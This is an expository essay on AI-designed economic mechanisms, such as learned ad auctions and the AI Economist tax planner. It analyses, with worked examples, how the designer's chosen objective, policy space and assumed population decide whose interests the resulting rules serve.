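# Whose objectives are embedded in AI-designed economic and social mechanisms

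## How an AI system designs an economic rule, and who supplies each part

In economics, a mechanism is a set of rules that turns what people do or report into outcomes such as prices, taxes or payouts. Auctions, income tax schedules and rules for dividing a common fund among partners are all mechanisms. Mechanism design, the study of how to write such rules, goes back to papers the economist Leonid Hurwicz published between 1960 and 1973. It starts from the result that somebody wants and looks for rules under which self-interested people will produce it.

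For most of that history, economists wrote the rules by hand, but computers now do part of the work. Novikov (2026), in *Mechanism Design and Active Systems Theory*, dates the arrival of learning AI systems as designers of mechanisms to 2023, but research began earlier. The best-known experiments on taxes and shared funds appeared between 2020 and 2022, and the idea of having a computer find the mechanism is about twenty years older.

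### Why the rules are hard to write

When a seller offers one painting to several buyers, each buyer knows what it is worth to them, but the seller does not and cannot make them reveal it. The rules of the sale therefore determine what buyers have an incentive to report. *Deep mechanism design*, a review of the field by Tacchetti, Koster and colleagues (2025), compares three sets of rules for sealed bids. If the seller fixes the price beforehand and the highest bidder wins, buyers exaggerate because a higher bid does not increase what they pay. If the winner pays their own bid, buyers bid less than the painting is worth to them. If the winner pays the second-highest bid, a buyer can do no better than to bid exactly what the painting is worth to them.

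Suppose a painting is worth 100 to a buyer and the highest rival bid is *m*. The buyer pays *m* if they win, so their own bid decides only whether they win. Bidding 120 instead of 100 changes the result only if *m* is between 100 and 120, and then the buyer pays more than the painting is worth to them. Bidding 80 changes it only if *m* is between 80 and 100, and then the buyer misses a purchase that would have left them better off. Economists call a rule *incentive compatible* when nobody gains by misreporting.

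Two rules can both be incentive compatible and still serve different people's interests. Suppose the seller has no use for the painting, and each of two buyers is equally likely to value it at anything from 0 to 100. The plain second-price auction earns the seller about 33 on average and always gives the painting to the buyer who values it more. A minimum price of 50 raises the average revenue to about 42, but one time in four both buyers value the painting below 50 and nobody gets it. Honest bidding is the best strategy in both auctions. A seller can use the auction theory Roger Myerson published in 1981 to find the minimum price that brings in the most revenue. Someone who cared only about getting the painting to the buyer who values it most would set no minimum.

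Calculations of this kind soon become too hard to do by hand, and economists have only partly solved the case of two bidders and two items. In *Complexity of Mechanism Design* (2002), Conitzer and Sandholm proposed that a computer design a new mechanism for each situation. The user enters the number of participants, the preferences each might have, the probability of each preference and an objective. The program returns the rule that does best on that objective among those under which nobody can gain by lying. Conitzer and Sandholm also proved that if the rule must name one outcome for certain, the problem is NP-complete, meaning that no known method solves every large case quickly. Allowing lotteries between outcomes makes the problem tractable.

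### Three families of machine-made rules, and their use so far

Automated mechanism design continues that proposal. Recent versions use neural networks, programs with many adjustable numbers. One such network, RegretNet, takes in bids and outputs who gets what and who pays what. Its training rewards revenue and penalises *regret*, the most a bidder could gain by misreporting. In *An Interpretable Automated Mechanism Design Framework with Large Language Models*, Liu, Guo and Conitzer (2025) use language models instead, aiming for readable rules.

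Learned auctions are already used in everyday commerce. *Neural Auction* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2021) reports deploying one in the advertising system of Taobao, Alibaba's shopping site. *NGA* (Zheng, Wang and colleagues, 2025), by a team at the Chinese delivery company Meituan, describes a commercial platform whose live ad auction was already learned, and reports testing a successor on 2% of the platform's traffic. Interest in these auctions comes from the money at stake. According to *Automated Mechanism Design* (Curry, Fan and colleagues), tuning a single parameter of Yahoo's ad auctions raised revenue by millions of dollars.

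Yet the same survey, from March 2025, says that to its authors' knowledge nobody had used "very general" techniques to deploy mechanisms of such importance. The Taobao system is consistent with that. It keeps the structure of an older auction, which ranks ads by a score and charges each winner the lowest bid that would have kept the slot, and the network supplies only the score. The auction the Meituan team describes is harder to reconcile with the survey's statement, because a learned model determines both the order of the ads and the payments. Even so, *Opening the Black Box of Neural Auction Mechanisms* (Kong, Liu and colleagues, November 2026) says that the opacity of such auctions hinders their adoption in high-stakes online transactions.

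The second family, simulated tax policy, puts two kinds of program into an artificial economy. Simulated agents work, trade and pay tax, and a planner sets the tax rates. The best-known example is the AI Economist, built at the software company Salesforce. Zheng, Trott and colleagues (2020), in *The AI Economist*, report trying one of its tax policies on paid online participants. A year later, Zheng, Trott and colleagues (2021), in *The AI Economist*, still called their results "not ready to be implemented as real-world policy".

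The third family consists of redistribution rules trained on votes, which use popularity in place of a welfare formula. In *Human-centered mechanism design with Democratic AI* (2022), Koster, Balaguer and colleagues recorded people playing an investment game, trained programs to imitate how they played and voted, and searched for the payout rule that would win the most votes from those programs. New groups of paid players then chose between that rule and its rivals. The DeepMind team calls this a research method and says explicitly that it is not "a recipe for deploying AI in the public sphere".

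In a review accepted in July 2024 and published in June 2025, Tacchetti and colleagues write that research remains "largely at a proof-of-concept stage" and is least ready where it touches wealth redistribution or public health. Several of them built the vote-trained rule, and one, David Parkes, helped build the AI Economist. They therefore have more reason to overstate progress than to play it down, which makes their modest verdict easier to believe. As of late 2026, learned auctions set the prices that real advertisers pay, while the founding work on tax planners and vote-trained rules goes no further than simulations and paid experiments.

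### The six parts of a design

Curry and colleagues put the design problem into one line:

maximise, over *a* and *p*, the average of *L*(*a*, *p*, *v*), where *v* comes from *P*

Here *a* is the rule for who gets what, *p* is the rule for who pays what, *v* is the participants' preferences, *P* is the population those preferences come from, and *L* is the "performance goal". Side conditions require that nobody gains by lying or loses by taking part. The computer takes *L* and *P* as given and varies *a* and *p*. If we also count the choices surrounding the formula, any AI-designed mechanism has six parts: a designer, an objective function, a policy space, simulated agents, a training procedure and an evaluation.

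The designer is the person or organisation that sets the objective and for whom the work is done. Novikov uses the older word "principal" for the participant who chooses the rules of the game and maximises their own criterion, whether revenue or social welfare. No theorem determines who the designer should be. An advertising platform has the role because it runs the site. The Salesforce researchers took the role on behalf of an imaginary government, and the DeepMind researchers took it on behalf of players in a game they had written.

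The next part is the objective function, the formula whose value the program tries to maximise. At Taobao it is a weighted sum of revenue, clicks and other measures, and Liu and colleagues list the weights among the inputs to the problem. A tax planner usually gets a social welfare function, which combines the situations of everyone in a group into one number. Economists have many such functions, and according to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026), how the AI Economist ranks against older tax rules depends on which one is chosen. The AI Economist's makers advertised in 2020 that users could optimise it for "any desired social outcome".

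The policy space is the set of rules the program may choose from, and the designer's engineers decide what it includes. The Salesforce planner sets a tax rate for each income bracket. It cannot move the brackets, give two people different schedules or direct the proceeds to the poor, because the researchers fixed the brackets and had the simulation return all revenue in equal shares. People also choose which instruments the planner has, so a program that can set only income tax rates cannot produce a wealth tax, however much computing power it uses. Tacchetti and colleagues argue that the researcher's imagination limited the rules available in older simulations, and that neural networks open up an "almost unbounded set of policies". Their claim holds for the shapes a schedule can take, but not for the choice of instruments.

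Training a rule on real people is too slow and expensive, so designers use simulated agents. They can specify an agent's objective, such as income after tax minus the burden of work, and let the agent learn to maximize it. That formula includes the designers' assumption about how much people dislike working. Alternatively, they can record real players and train programs to copy them, which means deciding whom to record and under which rules. Tacchetti and colleagues describe a circularity in this second method, because a good rule requires good copies of how people behave under it, but nobody can record that behaviour before the rule exists. Auction designers often need only a set of past bids or a table of probabilities, provided that honest bidding is in the bidders' interest.

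People also decide how to evaluate the new rule. They choose the baselines (the rival rules it is compared with), the measure of success, and the evaluation population (the real people on whom the finished mechanism is tried). The AI Economist compared its tax policy with no tax at all, a stylised version of the US federal schedule, and a formula by the economist Emmanuel Saez. For its live test, the Meituan team reported clicks, purchases, response time and revenue per thousand views, but not what advertisers gained or lost.

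### What the machine does

Engineers supply some of the remaining part, the training procedure. They write its algorithm and decide how long it runs, but they don't pick the tax rates or payouts it produces.

Tax planners and vote-trained rules rely on reinforcement learning, a process of trial, reward and adjustment. The planner starts with roughly random tax rates and no built-in economics. The simulation runs under those rates, and the objective function turns the outcome into a number, the reward. The algorithm then adjusts the network's settings slightly, making rates that preceded a high reward more likely and rates that preceded a low one less likely. The rates settle after a very large number of rounds (the Salesforce team says it compared billions of economic designs). Only the reward distinguishes a better tax from a worse one in this procedure. Designers of auction networks can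 often skip the trial and error, because they can calculate directly how a small change in the network alters revenue.

Unlike a fixed opponent in a game, people change their behaviour when tax rules change. If the planner raises the rate on high incomes, agents who earn them may work less, and the rate that looked best may no longer be. Two-level learning deals with this by training the agents and the planner together. On the inner level, each simulated agent adjusts its work and trade to get the most for itself under the current rules. On the outer level, the planner adjusts the rules to raise the objective function, given how the agents now behave. Formally, the planner looks for the tax rates that maximise social welfare, subject to every agent doing the best it can under those rates.

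In practice, the planner and the agents destabilise each other's training. If both adapt at the same speed, the planner keeps fitting its rules to behaviour the agents have just abandoned. Tacchetti and colleagues compare this to two pedestrians who step aside in the same direction and collide. One remedy is to let the agents adapt quickly in an inner loop while the planner changes slowly in an outer one. Zheng and colleagues at Salesforce instead trained in stages. They introduced the cost of labour gradually, then exposed the agents to highly random taxes until they could cope with almost any schedule, and only then let the planner optimise. Auctions mostly avoid the problem, because where honest bidding is the best strategy, the trainer can assume honest bids and does not need to train the bidders.

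A check on the method also shows that the AI contributes little to the outcome by itself. For an economy with a single round of work and tax, a formula that Saez derived in 2001 already gives the optimal tax schedule. Given the same welfare objective and the same simulated workers, the AI planner used search to find nearly the same schedule, with nearly the same welfare. Both methods require someone to specify first what counts as welfare.

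People supply five of the six parts, which raises the question of whose aims the finished rule carries. Some designers have presented their method as a way to avoid their own biases. Koster and colleagues write that researchers may be biased or differ from the general public, and that training on votes means they don't have to choose an objective for the problem at hand.

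## Find out whom the design is meant to serve

A program that designs mechanisms optimizes whatever objective its user enters. In Conitzer and Sandholm's original 2002 formulation, the objective can be any function that scores outcomes against the participants' preferences, and the sum of everyone's gains is only one common example. *Constrained Automated Mechanism Design for Infinite Games of Incomplete Information* (2012) likewise offers a method for "arbitrary designer objectives". Anyone judging a finished mechanism therefore has to find out who chose the objective and what the constraints leave for everyone else.

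### The problem the computer solves

The design formula given earlier, in which the computer varies the allocation rule *a* and the payment rule *p* to raise the designer's objective *L*, still needs its side conditions written out. Take one participant whose true preference is *t*, and let *u*(*w*) be their gain if they report *w*, meaning the true value to them of what they get minus what they pay. The full problem is:

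maximise, over *a* and *p*, the average of *L*(*a*, *p*, *v*), where *v* comes from *P*,

subject, for every participant, to

*u*(*t*) ≥ *u*(*w*) for every possible report *w* (incentive compatibility)

*u*(*t*) ≥ 0 (voluntary participation, which economists also call individual rationality)

The zero represents not taking part. In the strict version of incentive compatibility, reporting honestly must be each participant's best choice whatever the others report. A looser version requires only that honesty be best on average, provided everyone else is honest. The looser version often lets the designer score higher on the objective, but it depends on the assumed probabilities being right.

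Incentive compatibility does not, in principle, require the designer to concede anything to the participants. Conitzer and Sandholm give the standard argument. Suppose people do well by lying in some mechanism, and the designer puts an interface in front of it. People tell the interface their true preferences, and it submits the lies they would have chosen for themselves. The outcome is the same as before, and nobody has a reason to lie to the interface. The condition therefore spares participants the work of figuring out how to bid, but the designer can still get any result that strategic bidding would have produced.

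In a second paper, from 2004, Conitzer and Sandholm studied a self-interested designer, who cares only about the outcome and the money collected. The participants' preferences matter to this designer only because each participant must end up at least as well off as if they had stayed away. Without that condition, a program that maximizes revenue would set unlimited charges. The computation turned out to be about as hard as it is for a benevolent designer.

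### One auction, two objectives

The second-price painting auction from earlier shows how much the objective can change when everything else stays fixed. The two bidders' values now run from 0 to 1 instead of 0 to 100, to keep the arithmetic simple.

With no reserve (minimum) price, the painting always goes to the bidder who values it more. The higher of the two values averages 8/12 and the lower averages 4/12. Total welfare, the value the painting has for whoever ends up with it, therefore averages 8/12. The seller collects 4/12 of that on average, and the bidders keep the other 4/12.

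If the seller now sets a reserve of 1/2, both values fall below it a quarter of the time and nobody buys. Half of the time, exactly one bidder's value is above the reserve, and that bidder pays 1/2, which adds 1/4 to average revenue. In the remaining quarter, both values are above it, and the winner pays the lower one, which averages 2/3. That adds 1/6, for a total of 5/12. The winner values the painting at 3/4 on average when only one bidder is above the reserve and at 5/6 when both are. Weighting these values by their probabilities gives an average welfare of 7/12.

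| | No reserve | Reserve of 1/2 |
|---|---|---|
| Total welfare | 8/12 | 7/12 |
| Seller's revenue | 4/12 | 5/12 |
| Bidders' gain | 4/12 | 2/12 |

The bidders lose two units for every unit the seller gains. Both auctions nevertheless satisfy incentive compatibility and voluntary participation in full.

Designers can also choose a compromise between revenue and the bidders' gain. For a reserve of *r*, revenue is 1/3 + *r*² − 4*r*³/3 and the bidders' gain is 1/3 − *r*² + 2*r*³/3. Suppose the designer counts one unit of bidders' gain as worth *k* units of revenue. Setting the derivative of the weighted sum to zero gives a best reserve of (1 − *k*)/(2 − *k*). A designer who ignores the bidders (*k* = 0) picks 1/2, one who counts them at half weight picks 1/3, and one who counts them equally picks 0. An outsider who knew the distribution of bidders' values could calculate *k* from the reserve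 price.

### How RegretNet learns an auction for the seller

Nobody has a general formula for the highest-revenue auction when several items are for sale. In *Optimal Auctions through Deep Learning*, Dütting, Feng and colleagues (2017) trained a neural network, RegretNet, to find high-revenue auctions. They took the seller's side, as most auction theory on revenue does, and assumed that the seller knows the distribution of the bidders' values.

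They drew 640,000 sets of values from that distribution for training. An allocation network takes each set as bids and outputs the probability that each bidder gets each item, with the remaining probability that the item goes unsold. A payment network outputs a fraction between 0 and 1 for each bidder, who pays that fraction of the expected value of their allocation, as calculated from their bids. Since the fraction cannot exceed 1, an honest bidder never pays more than that expected value, so the design guarantees voluntary participation.

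Incentive compatibility takes more work. For each bidder, an inner search starts from some false bid and keeps adjusting it in whatever direction raises the bidder's gain. The gain from the best lie it finds, minus the gain from honesty, is the regret. In simplified form, training then minimises

loss = −(average revenue) + λ × (regret) + (ρ/2) × (regret)²

The algorithm periodically raises λ in proportion to the remaining regret, so training concentrates on revenue early and on honesty later. The first term represents the seller's interest. The bidders' interests enter only through the regret terms, which are zero even if the auction leaves bidders almost nothing, as long as they couldn't get more by lying.

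The results were good for sellers. With one buyer and two items, a case where theorists already knew the best incentive-compatible auction, RegretNet earned 0.554 with regret below 0.001, compared with 0.550 for the known best. Dütting and colleagues explain that RegretNet could earn slightly more because its regret was not quite zero. They also trained auctions for five bidders and ten items, well beyond what theorists had solved.

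Other researchers have trained networks to return money to participants instead. A government selling a licence to build a hospital may want it to go to whoever values it most, without making money from the sale. It can use a Vickrey–Clarke–Groves (VCG) auction, in which each winner pays for the loss their presence causes the others. For a single item, this is the second-price auction. Participants bid honestly, but the auctioneer ends up with their money. *Learning Optimal Redistribution Mechanisms through Neural Networks* (2018) introduced networks that return the surplus as rebates. According to *Redistribution in Public Project Problems via Neural Networks* (2022), each participant's rebate depends only on the other people's bids, and training maximises the total returned without letting it exceed the total collected.

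A simple example shows why rebates can preserve honesty. Suppose three people bid for one item, and each gets back a third of the lower of the other two bids. Nobody's bid affects their own rebate, so honest bidding is still best. With values spread evenly from 0 to 1, the auctioneer collects 1/2 on average and gives back 1/3. RegretNet and the rebate networks share most of their methods and differ mainly in whose money the training formula counts. *ProportionNet* (2020) extends RegretNet to balance revenue against fairness.

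Most later work still optimises for revenue. *EGA-V2* (2025), a design for industrial advertising systems, aims to maximise revenue while keeping regret at zero, as RegretNet does. Measured regret depends on how thoroughly the test searches for profitable lies. *Bridging the Gap Between Estimated and True Regret* (You, Zhuang and colleagues, 2026) repeated that search with a stronger method. With three bidders and ten items, each worth at most 1 to a bidder, RegretNet's regret stayed at 0.0016. The regret of RegretFormer, a successor introduced in *Optimal-er Auctions through Attention* (2022), rose from a reported 0.005 to 0.366. RegretFormer's original test had started the search from a single random lie, while RegretNet's had started from a thousand.

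RegretFormer had also shown about 12% more revenue than RegretNet in that setting. You et al. conclude that the extra revenue probably came from giving up incentive compatibility. This hurts the seller as well, because the revenue figure assumes honest bids that the auction gives people no reason to make. The bidders who gain are those with the resources to search for a profitable false bid.

### Which goals advertising platforms weight

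Alibaba has published unusually full accounts of a deployed case. In *Optimizing Multiple Performance Metrics with Deep GSP Auctions for E-commerce Advertising*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2020) name three groups with a stake in the ads on Taobao: shoppers, advertisers and the platform. Their system, Deep GSP, was the forerunner of the Taobao auction described earlier, and it too maximises a weighted sum and takes the weights as given. They say platforms commonly change those weights over time. A platform might, for instance, stress clicks and revenue in ordinary weeks, and purchases and sales value during shopping festivals. Liu and colleagues, describing the successor system, say the platform may adjust the weights to suit its business strategies for users and advertisers. Neither account describes advertisers or shoppers helping to set the weights.

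The weights made a large difference. On August 1, 2020, the Alibaba team ran versions of Deep GSP with different objectives on 1% of Taobao's traffic and compared each with the standard auction. It measured revenue, clicks, purchases and sales value per ad shown.

| Trained to raise | Revenue | Clicks | Purchases | Sales value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | +5.2% | +3.1% | +0.8% | −2.0% |
| Revenue and clicks | −0.3% | +12.8% | +20.0% | +7.5% |
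| Revenue and sales value | +0.2% | +3.3% | +3.6% | +38.7% |
| All five measures (these and additions to the shopping cart) | +1.8% | +6.2% | +5.9% | +3.7% |

The test lasted only one day, so the exact percentages should be treated with some caution. But the engineers, method and site were the same throughout, and changing the objective moved sales value from a small loss to a gain of more than a third. Advertisers care about sales, so the last column partly reflects their interests, but none of the five measures counts what they have left after paying for their ads.

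Deep GSP protects that remainder with a separate constraint. When the platform changes objectives, each advertiser's gain must stay above a fraction 1 − ε of what it was under a benchmark auction, which can be the one already running. The platform chooses both the benchmark and ε. In an offline simulation of a switch from revenue to clicks, setting ε = 0 kept advertisers at 99.9% of their earlier gain but limited the platform to 72.7% of what it could achieve on its new objective. Without the constraint, the platform reached 100% and advertisers fell to 64% of their earlier gain, a loss that incentive compatibility and voluntary participation did not prevent.

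Some later ad auctions leave advertisers out of the objective. *A Joint Auction Framework with Externalities and Adaptation* (2025) names revenue and user experience as the platform's two core metrics and uses a single parameter to set how much one counts against the other. Zheng and colleagues at Meituan do the same with a parameter fixed at 5. Both designs account for advertisers' interests through the honesty and participation conditions.

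JTransNet goes further and maximises revenue alone. It sells ad slots to pairs of one store and one brand. Zhang, Huang and colleagues, several of them at Meituan, describe it in *Deterministic-Allocation and Anonymous Joint Advertising in E-commerce Platforms* (2025) as the first auction of RegretNet's general type to be used in industry. In a month-long test on 40% of a platform's traffic, it raised revenue by 1.87% over the auction it replaced, and the platform then adopted it fully.

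In the first of three offline experiments on real auction logs, JTransNet raised revenue at the bidders' expense. A VCG auction produced total welfare of 57.7 and revenue of 17.2, leaving the bidders 40.5. JTransNet produced almost the same welfare, 57.0, but revenue of 31.2, leaving the bidders 25.8, or 36% less. The team praises JTransNet's ability to "harmonize revenue and social welfare" and reports both figures for each auction, but not the bidders' share. The platform had not been running a VCG auction, so this difference is not what advertisers lost when it switched. An older revenue-maximising design, which satisfies incentive compatibility exactly, left the bidders even less, at 21.3.

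### What the two conditions protect

Viljoen, Goldenfein and McGuigan, in *Design choices* (2021), argue that cases like these break the promise that earned mechanism design its good reputation. In the classical theory, the designer lacks information, participants choose freely, and the rules steer their choices towards social welfare. A platform, by contrast, collects data on its participants, infers their preferences from past behaviour and keeps adjusting the rules. Viljoen and colleagues conclude that platforms use the theory's prestige to justify markets that serve the designer. They argue similarly about ride-hailing and delivery apps, which use surge prices partly to move drivers around without giving them orders.

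Their most telling example is the reserve price in Google's search auctions. They cite a 2020 report by Scott Morton and Dinielli with evidence that buyers in most of these auctions pay the reserve. This suggests that Google has learned to set it between the highest and second-highest bids. In the painting auction, a seller who could always set the reserve just under the higher value would take nearly the whole 8/12, leaving the bidders almost nothing.

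Incentive compatibility offers little help here. A reserve price that depended on a buyer's current bid would violate it, but one based on last month's bids does not, because bidding honestly is still the best strategy within any single round. Over many rounds, though, an honest bidder shows the seller how much to charge next time. Researchers who build learned auctions rarely test for this. *LLM-Auction* (2025), a design for placing ads in language models' answers, uses fixed bids in single rounds and notes that this is the usual protocol for learned mechanisms.

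Viljoen and colleagues overstate part of their critique when they write that automated mechanism design has little concern for truthful mechanisms. Conitzer and Sandholm made truthfulness a condition of the problem, and the regret penalty in RegretNet exists only to promote it. The description fits practice on some platforms better. The JTransNet team considered exact incentive compatibility but chose approximate, partly because it can bring in more revenue. They add that advertisers will bid more or less honestly anyway, because working out the best lie usually takes too much effort.

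A defender of the platforms can reply that the two conditions and competition already protect participants. Engineers at Alibaba and Meituan make parts of this case in their papers. Liu and colleagues point out that truthful auctions spare advertisers from optimising their bids, and that no advertiser pays more than the maximum it named. The JTransNet team rejected auctions that allocate slots by lottery, partly because advertisers find lotteries hard to understand and accept, and might leave.

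The painting auction shows when that reply works. Suppose a rival seller offers an equally good painting to the same two bidders with no reserve. Each bidder's expected gain is 2/12 there and 1/12 under the reserve of 1/2, so both go to the rival. In the formal problem, competition replaces the zero in the participation condition with the value of the best alternative. Without a good alternative, the condition guarantees only that people end up no worse off than with nothing. Viljoen and colleagues describe Google's position in display advertising as a near monopoly. Meituan changed the form of its auction because it risked losing advertisers, but the objective was still revenue.

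What "honest" means also depends on what the designer thinks participants want. The standard theory assumes that advertisers maximise value minus payment. Liu and colleagues observed that many advertisers on Taobao instead try to get the most value they can while keeping the price below a limit, and care about paying less only when the value is equal. Taobao's auction is guaranteed to be incentive compatible only for advertisers like these. They may well be most of the platform's customers, but an advertiser who cares about profit might do better by bidding low and taking a cheaper slot.

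Shoppers have no such guarantee. They do not bid, so neither condition covers them, and their interests count only as far as the platform gives weight to clicks, purchases or user experience.

### Whose preferences the designer assumes

An auction can also favour some people over others through *P*, the assumed population. Suppose a seller believes the two bidders' values run from 0 to 1 and sets the reserve at 1/2, but the values really run from 0 to 0.6. The painting now sells less than a third of the time. Compared with having no reserve, the seller loses about a quarter of the average revenue, which falls from 0.20 to 0.15, and the bidders lose almost all of their gain, which falls from 0.20 to about 0.015, even though honest bidding is still optimal.

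The assumption matters even more when the seller sorts people into groups. In Myerson's revenue-maximising auction for this case, if the seller believes that a bidder's value is spread evenly between 0 and *h*, the bidder's score is twice the bid minus *h*, and the highest positive score wins. Suppose one bidder belongs to a group with *h* = 1 and the other to a richer group with *h* = 2. A bid of 0.8 from the first scores 0.6, and a bid of 1.2 from the second scores 0.4, so the painting goes to the bidder who values it less. The second bidder also faces a reserve of 1 instead of 1/2. Someone whom the seller has wrongly placed in the richer group faces the same lower score and higher reserve, and bidding honestly does not correct the mistake.

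Learned auctions take their *P* from the data or assumptions their makers supply. *LLM-Auction* used real advertisements but drew its bids at random from the whole numbers 1 to 100 and generated its users' queries from 3,000 synthetic profiles, so its results cannot show how the auction would treat actual advertisers. Results can also vary widely with the assumption chosen. *DiffAuction* (2026), which auctions the content of AI-generated advertising images, earned 4% to 5% more than a baseline built on Myerson's rule when advertisers' values were correlated and about 51% more when they were independent.

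Designers can even choose an assumption because it raises revenue. A platform doesn't know how many purchases a new ad will bring, so it starts from an estimate and corrects it as data come in. *Auctions Meet Bandits* (2025) compared starting estimates and found that 0.002 gave the most efficient allocation of ads, while 0.1, fifty times as high, gave the most revenue. The inflated estimate pushes new ads up the ranking, so more of them finish second, which raises the price that the winning established advertiser pays for the slot.

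## Read the reward given to a tax planner

Unlike a seller who wants revenue, a government that sets taxes needs an objective that compares people, because almost any change in the rates leaves some better off and others worse off. When an AI planner designs the tax schedule, the formula for its reward contains that comparison. Anyone who can read the formula can work out how much each person's income counts before looking at the tax rates.

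The AI Economist is the natural example, since much of the later work on tax planners builds on it. Zheng and colleagues released a first version in April 2020 and published a revised one in *Science Advances* in May 2022. In the revision, they added an objective, strengthened the main baseline and changed what they meant by "utilitarian".

### The economy and the rates the planner can set

The economy is a simple video game called Gather-Trade-Build. Four simulated agents share a grid of 25 by 25 squares, or ten share a grid of 40 by 40. They collect wood and stone, trade both on a market, and turn one unit of each into a house, which earns them coins. Agents differ in building skill. In the 2020 version the least skilled earned 11.3 coins per house and the most skilled 22.2. Every action also costs some labour, and each agent learns to maximise its utility, a measure of how well off it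 is:

*u* = (*C*^(1 − η) − 1)/(1 − η) − *L*

Here *C* is the agent's coins, *L* is the labour it has spent, and η sets how quickly extra coins lose their value as the agent gets richer. A game lasts 1,000 steps, divided into ten tax years. The agents took up different jobs without being programmed to. Those with little building skill gathered wood and stone and sold them to the most skilled, who built the houses.

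The researchers adjusted the skills, the labour costs and η until incomes under US tax rates roughly matched the American distribution. They then trained the agents for 50 million steps without taxes and, in the 2022 version, for another billion steps with taxes while the planner learned alongside them.

At the start of each tax year, the planner sets a rate for each of seven income brackets. Zheng and colleagues copied the brackets from the US federal schedule for single filers, with one coin standing for $1,000, so the lowest bracket ends at 9.7 coins and the highest begins at 510.3. In the 2022 version, each rate is a multiple of 5% between 0 and 100%, which allows about 1.8 billion schedules. The simulation returns all revenue to agents in equal shares, so none of it funds schools or hospitals. Because no rate is negative, the planner cannot top up low wages. Agents have no way to hide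 income from the planner.

However, agents can move income from one year to another. High earners learned to alternate high-income years with low-income ones, which lowered their total tax. People in a real economy have many other ways to respond to taxes, and *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* notes that how the AI Economist ranks against older tax rules depends on leaving those responses out.

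### What "equality times productivity" rewards

The planner's only training objective in 2020, and one of two in 2022, was equality multiplied by productivity. Write *x* for the coins an agent holds after taxes and transfers, *N* for the number of agents and *T* for the total of all their coins. Then:

productivity = *T*

Gini index = (sum of |*x*ᵢ − *x*ⱼ| over all *i* and *j*) / (2*NT*)

equality = 1 − Gini index × *N*/(*N* − 1)

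Equality is 1 when everyone has the same amount and 0 when one agent has everything. Zheng and colleagues describe the product as a trade-off between the two goals. Rewriting it as a weighted sum of incomes makes it much easier to see whom it favours.

The sum in the Gini index counts every pair of agents twice. Let *D* be the sum of the income gaps with each pair counted once. The Gini index is then *D*/(*NT*), and multiplying out the product gives

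equality × productivity = *T* − *D*/(*N* − 1)

Now line the agents up from poorest to richest. The *k*-th poorest is the richer member of *k* − 1 pairs and the poorer member of *N* − *k* pairs. Their income therefore enters *D* with a plus sign *k* − 1 times and with a minus sign *N* − *k* times, or 2*k* − *N* − 1 times on balance. It also enters *T* once. The weight on the *k*-th poorest agent's income is therefore

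1 − (2*k* − *N* − 1)/(*N* − 1) = 2(*N* − *k*)/(*N* − 1)

With four agents, the weights from poorest to richest are 2, 4/3, 2/3 and 0. With ten, they fall from 2 to 0 in steps of 2/9.

The richest agent's income therefore has zero weight, however many agents there are. It can raise the score only when it reaches other agents through taxes or purchases of wood and stone. The weights average 1, so collecting a coin in tax and returning it in equal shares changes the score by 1 minus the payer's weight. In the four-agent economy, before anyone changes their behaviour, taxing one coin this way adds 1 to the score if it comes from the richest agent and 1/3 if it comes from the second richest. It subtracts 1/3 if the coin comes from the second poorest agent and 1 if it comes from the poorest.

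The weights depend only on the order of the agents' incomes, not on the distance between them. The second-poorest agent's coins count two-thirds as much as the poorest agent's, whether their incomes differ by one coin or fifty.

The planner's reward counts only coins, whereas the agents' own utility also subtracts labour. Two tax schedules that leave everyone with the same coins therefore get the same score, even if everyone has to work twice as long under one of them.

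The reward also gives more weight to early gains than to late ones. At each step the planner receives the change in the score, and training discounts later changes by a factor of 0.998 per step. An improvement at the end of the tenth year therefore counts about 14% as much as one at the start of the first. In 2022 Zheng and colleagues explained that a factor below 1 has practical benefits in training and that they did not otherwise tune it.

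The product is closely related to a measure that the economist Amartya Sen proposed in 1976, average income multiplied by one minus the Gini index. Sen derived it from the idea that a person's weight should depend on their place in the income ranking. Scaled up from an average to a total, his measure gives four people weights of 7/4, 5/4, 3/4 and 1/4, from poorest to richest, so the richest person still counts a little. In the four-player game, the factor *N*/(*N* − 1), which makes equality exactly zero when one agent owns everything, removes the richest player's weight. The factor would hardly matter in a country of millions.

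### Three tax policies and three winners

An invented example shows how much depends on the formula. Suppose four people end up with the following incomes under three tax policies:

| Policy | Final incomes | Total income | Equality × productivity | Poorest person's income |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No tax | 10, 30, 40, 100 | **180** | 86.7 | 10 |
| Moderate tax | 20, 35, 45, 70 | 170 | **116.7** | 20 |
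| Heavy tax | 24, 28, 30, 38 | 120 | 105.3 | **24** |

For the moderate tax, the product is 2 × 20 + 4/3 × 35 + 2/3 × 45 + 0 × 70 = 116.7. A designer who cares about total income will choose no tax, one who uses equality times productivity will choose the moderate tax, and one who cares only about the poorest person will choose the heavy tax. All three could use the same training algorithm and simulated agents.

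The zero weight on the richest person's income also means that the score under the moderate tax would still be 116.7 if that person had 700 instead of 70 and everyone else's income stayed the same. Total income would rise from 170 to 800, but equality would fall by exactly enough to cancel the rise.

Small changes to the formula can also matter. Sen's measure, again scaled to a total, gives 110 for no tax, 130 for the moderate tax and 109 for the heavy one. The moderate tax still scores highest, but the heavy tax drops from second place to last because the richest person's 100 coins under no tax now add to the score.

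### "Utilitarian" changes its meaning

The other objective in the 2022 paper does take effort into account. It is a weighted sum of the agents' utilities:

social welfare = ω₁*u*₁ + ω₂*u*₂ + … + ω*ₙuₙ*

The weights ω again determine how much each agent counts. In 2020 Zheng and colleagues listed three possible choices: equal weights ("utilitarian"), weights that count only the poorest ("Rawlsian", after the philosopher John Rawls), and weights of one divided by an agent's coins ("inverse income-weighted"). These names follow ordinary usage, in which a utilitarian adds up everyone's utility, counting each person equally.

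Two years later Zheng and colleagues used "utilitarian" for the whole family of weighted sums, and trained on a version with weights inversely proportional to income, so an agent with 10 coins has ten times the weight of one with 100. They state this in the text and label the objective in the charts as inverse-income weighted utility. But in the abstract they write only that the AI Economist improves "utilitarian social welfare", and an economist who reads no further will probably assume equal weights. The full text is also slightly inconsistent, because the weights depend on income before tax in the main section but on the coins an agent holds after tax in the methods formula.

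The three invented policies show the difference between the two meanings. If utility is the logarithm of income (the formula for *u* with η = 1 and effort left out), the equally weighted sum of utilities is 14.0 for no tax, 14.6 for the moderate tax and 13.5 for the heavy tax. With weights that are inversely proportional to final income and add up to one, the scores are 2.86, 3.45 and 3.36. The moderate tax scores highest both times, but the lowest score goes to the heavy tax with equal weights and to no tax with inverse weights.

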